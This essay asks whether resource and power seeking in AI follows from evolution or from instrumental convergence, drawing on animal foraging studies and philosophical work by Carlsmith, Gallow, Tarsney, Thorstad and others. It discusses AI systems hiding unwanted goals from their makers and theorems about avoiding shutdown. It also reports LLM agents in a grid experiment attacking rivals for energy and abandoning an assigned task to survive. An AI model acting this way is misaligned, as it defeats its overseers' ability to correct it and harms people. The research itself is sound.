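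Arbital uses air travel to show that people can pursue something as a means without a separate drive for it. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. Evolution, however, often did produce separate drives for things that are useful as means. People are curious about things that will never be of use to them, while a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for information only where it might lead to more paperclips.

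Several of the animals in this report behave more as if they value an activity for itself than as a means to something else. Tinaja cavefish overeat in a laboratory that feeds them three times a day, and scrub-jays hide stones. Similar behavior evolved in a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which trees sheltered artificial creatures from predators. The creatures became so strongly attracted to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve to death rather than leave them.

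Organisms' drives vary, but their drives to acquire resources are probably similar because selection favoured similar ones, which is the claim made in the objection.

### When an organism has a single goal

Whether step 2 is true depends on what counts as an organism's goal. Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent, which he calls *unity of purpose*, is that its traits all serve the same goal.

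The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* shows that an organism's traits don't always serve a single aim. Some males carry an X chromosome with genes that disrupt sperm production, so they produce no sperm with a Y chromosome. These males have far fewer viable sperm than others, which doesn't benefit them, but every remaining sperm carries the X, so the X chromosome benefits. Their mating behaviour still promotes their own reproduction. A biologist who assumed that sperm production served the same aim would misunderstand it.

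Okasha's condition supports the objection more than the argument from biology. Organisms usually have unity of purpose, but their unified goal is then fitness, which is the same for every species. An organism without unity of purpose has no single goal that we could compare with another's. To find real variety, we have to look at the goals that animals represent to themselves. That excludes plants, yeast and most of the simpler animals, leaving a much smaller group of mammals and birds, all fairly closely related.

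### One reserve with many uses

The best support for the argument from biology is that a single organism can use energy for many purposes. A rufous hummingbird, for example, can use nectar to stay warm, chase a rival or migrate to Mexico.

A general resource is especially valuable to an animal that can't tell what it will need. Suppose a bird will face one of three equally likely needs next month: a cold spell, a long flight or a hungry chick. It can prepare fully for one, such as by growing thicker feathers for the cold, or it can put on fat, which meets 70% of whichever need arises. Preparing for one need meets a third of the bird's needs on average, so fat is about twice as good. Fat would still be better if it met only 40% of each need.

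In Thorstad's terms, this supports Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. It also explains why the single criterion of reproduction favoured acquisition in so many environments, since almost every way of leaving descendants takes energy. The selection reading therefore also relies on a limited form of convergence. The disagreement is about whether this convergence extends to goals unrelated to reproduction.

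Evidence from animals may not settle this question, because all these uses of energy belong to a living body, which burns fuel even at rest and has to grow before it can breed. An agent with no body to maintain might have goals that take very little energy to achieve.

A convergent strategy also has to be better than the alternatives for most goals, not just useful. In Arbital's example, paying someone $20,000 to get you to San Francisco would achieve your goal, but it wouldn't be sensible if another seller charges $400. For animals, using less energy, as sloths do, is often a good alternative to acquiring more.

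### Animals that plan

If an animal worked out for itself that a store of food would be useful, that would be evidence for Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents go after what would help them, because its behaviour would follow from its goal and not from a separate drive to hoard. Scrub-jays are the best-known candidates, because in one experiment they stored food where they had previously gone without breakfast. Okasha reports that Nicola Clayton and her colleagues also found that the jays put off hiding food when other birds were watching and chose places that others couldn't see, apparently to guard against theft. Clayton and her colleagues argue that only beliefs, desires and memories explain this. Okasha tentatively accepts that some animals act on goals they represent, but warns that simple mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks planned.

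Even if jays do plan, they plan for an evolved goal, and storing nuts is about the most direct way to avoid hunger. Better evidence would come from planners with very different goals that chose the same means, and people are the obvious example. One person wants to write operas, another wants to climb mountains, and many have goals that lead them to have fewer children, yet nearly all of them want money. Money is too recent for selection to have given us a specific drive for it, so its appeal must depend largely on what people can do with it.

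People are therefore better evidence for convergence than hummingbirds are. But their goals don't vary independently of selection either, because people also seek money to buy food, comfort and status, which they want for evolved reasons.

Most people also stop well short of getting all the money they could. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might well fail. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote an influential 2022 report on power-seeking AI, agrees that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company, but he thinks most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Both seem right, and sunbirds behave in much the same way,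 since how far they go to control a resource depends on how much effort it takes.

### Machines that did not evolve

If the drive to acquire came only from selection, we might expect a machine that never evolved to lack it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI has no survival instinct, and so no impulse to dominate others, because it never had to evolve. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, quotes their view that intelligence provides "merely the means" to achieve a goal, and reports their claim that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence.

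This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to seize territory because chimpanzees are intelligent and do so, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence. If intelligence helps a system find the means to whatever goal it has, and resources are a means to most goals, an intelligent system could seek resources without any instinct to do so.

Carlsmith replies similarly, in an argument quoted by Tarsney (2025) in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", so a system with unintended objectives will generally have an incentive to gain it. This argument does not depend on how humans or other animals behave. Carlsmith takes another version of the objection more seriously, which is that evolution was not aimed at producing creatures that leave power alone, whereas AI developers can train for this, and doing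 so may not be very hard.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems because they meet Lewontin's conditions for it: they differ from one another, some last and spread more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. He expects economic and national competition to favour the most effective systems, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive and seek power.

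Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but reject the conclusion. Which traits spread depends largely on who or what does the selecting, and the conditions don't specify that. Many dogs are meek because people killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. Other breeders used the same process to produce fighting dogs. Researchers have also bred some honeybees to hoard pollen and others to store little.

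Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. This doesn't make them safe, because an army could select the most lethal ones. But commercial competition doesn't have to favour dangerous products. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, partly through regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce the selfishness he fears in systems that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money.

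I think Boudry and Friederich's distinction is right about selection, but their treatment of deception is less convincing. They consider a system that hides selfish aims so that its makers will keep it, and object that such a system would have to be selfish already. But a system with some other unwanted goal would also have a reason to hide it if its makers would otherwise remove or change the system. Instrumental convergence could therefore lead to deception without any earlier selection for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave instrumental convergence aside, so their objections address Hendrycks's argument but not Bostrom's.

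In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler also compares AI development to breeding domestic animals. An organism that dies before breeding passes nothing on, so every lineage has been under pressure to stay alive. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and developers keep the designs and training methods that produce useful systems. This process doesn't optimise for an individual system's persistence, and Drexler concludes that foundational survival drives don't emerge by default. He worries more about systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media feeds do.

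Drexler accepts that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions hold. He emphasises the condition that a system must actually pursue final goals, not merely reason about them when asked. This limits where the arguments apply, but it may not exclude many AI systems. He acknowledges that they can and do behave in goal-directed ways. A system working through a long task has something like a goal until it finishes, and extra computing power or money may help it finish.

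### How far convergence holds without biology

Some philosophers have asked what follows from rational choice alone, with no assumptions about how an agent came to exist. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He looks for choices that she is more likely to make than some of the alternatives, even if they are still unlikely. He finds that she would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or staying alive.

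In one of Gallow's examples, an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk. Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue, because pursuing something takes effort and can fail. Economic defendability involves the same distinction. More nectar per flower would usually be useful to a sunbird, but it may not be worth the effort of chasing away rivals.

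Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence. He describes an agent's position by the gambles available to the agent, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power could have this effect, although he admits that treating them as useful for every goal takes quite a bit of idealisation.

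These results don't really conflict with Gallow's. Tarsney compares positions in which an agent has gained possibilities without losing any, while Gallow takes into account what the agent gives up to gain them.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no definition of power can always predict what agents with unknown goals will do. The example in his proof can be shown with four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth. The table gives the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

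| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome except one | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

The first agent should choose A and the second should choose B. Without knowing what an agent wants, we can't say which position gives it more power.

A small bird faces a similar trade-off, because carrying more fat makes it less likely to starve but more likely to be caught by a hawk. The general theory of power can't determine how fat the bird should be, so biologists have to estimate both risks.

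Tarsney thinks convergence will predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they like. It predicts much less where an agent has strong rivals and seeking power is risky. Every animal in this report faces such rivals and risks, so a hummingbird's restraint may be weak evidence about an agent that faces no serious competition.

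Thorstad, who doubts that the leading arguments show agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, objects to counting goals and options. Turner and colleagues' theorems imply that, for most ways of reassigning values to outcomes, an agent does better by avoiding a state it can never leave, such as being switched off. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. By the same reasoning, most agents should enter Dreamland because it offers so many options. We might answer that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, but then the number of options was a poor guide to begin with.

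He also doubts that reassigned values describe agents we are likely to meet. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could write down the opposite preferences, but he could not easily have ended up with them. The theorems include goals that no real process may ever produce, and the biological evidence covers only goals that natural selection produced, so neither is a good substitute for knowing what goals an actual agent is likely to have.

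### Agents whose goals vary independently

To separate the convergence reading from the selection reading, we would need agents whose goals vary for reasons unconnected with selection for survival. Researchers could assign goals to artificial agents at random, in a world where energy helps with some goals and not with others. They could then change the world and see how the agents respond:

| Change | Agent that gathers energy as a means | Agent with a drive to gather energy |
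|---|---|---|
| Energy no longer helps with the goal | Stops gathering | Keeps gathering |
| The goal takes only ten units of energy | Stops soon after ten units | May carry on past ten |
| Another resource now does what energy did | Switches to the new resource | Keeps gathering energy |

Such an experiment could shift our beliefs much further than the biology does. If widespread gathering were 80% likely with convergence and 20% likely without it, observing it would raise the probability of convergence from 50% to 80%.

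An experiment at OpenAI came fairly close to this. Researchers trained simulated players of hide-and-seek, rewarding hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Neither side received a reward for handling objects, yet both learned to control boxes and ramps. Hiders used boxes to block the way into their room. Seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it in place before the seekers could reach it.

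Players that had never been selected for survival thus came to use the same means for opposite goals. But there were only two goals, and the designers had supplied objects that were useful in the game. Training also reinforced whatever helped a side win, so the players may have learned something closer to habits than plans.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes an experiment that looks much more like foraging. Researchers placed agents on a grid inspired by Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell. Eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled the agents. Staying still used one unit of energy per step and moving used two, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Reproducing took 150 units, as much as 75 moves. Each agent could see energy sources and other agents in a five-by-five area around it and could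 send messages slightly farther.

The researchers told the agents about their surroundings and the actions available, but did not explicitly tell them to survive. The agents reproduced anyway, and when energy was scarce, some attacked others for it. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly area, and many abandoned the task to avoid dying.

The treasure test doesn't fit instrumental convergence very well. In that theory, survival is a means to the agent's goal, and an agent that wanted only the treasure would gain nothing by surviving without it. Giving up the treasure to survive looks more like a drive to survive, or an imitation of one.

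Imitation is a serious possibility, because language models learn from human writing. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel". Evolution shaped the people who wrote the training text, and they wrote a great deal about staying alive and fighting over food. A world where agents lose energy and die when it reaches zero also closely resembles a survival game, and the training text probably describes many of those. Selection for reproduction and instrumental convergence can therefore both explain what the agents did.

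Human writing also contains many examples of restraint. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, one of the models in the grid experiment, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. A model's answer may differ from what it would do as an agent, but the example suggests that training text could make a model less acquisitive than its assigned goal requires, as well as more.

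Researchers could reduce the problem by giving energy a meaningless name and removing any mention of death or reproduction. If a model gathered "energy" but ignored an unfamiliar substance with the same effects, it would probably be imitating what it had read. If it gathered the substance only when doing so helped with its task, it would be treating the substance as a means. A cleaner test would use agents that learn without human text, as the hide-and-seek players did, but would randomly assign them many goals instead of two.
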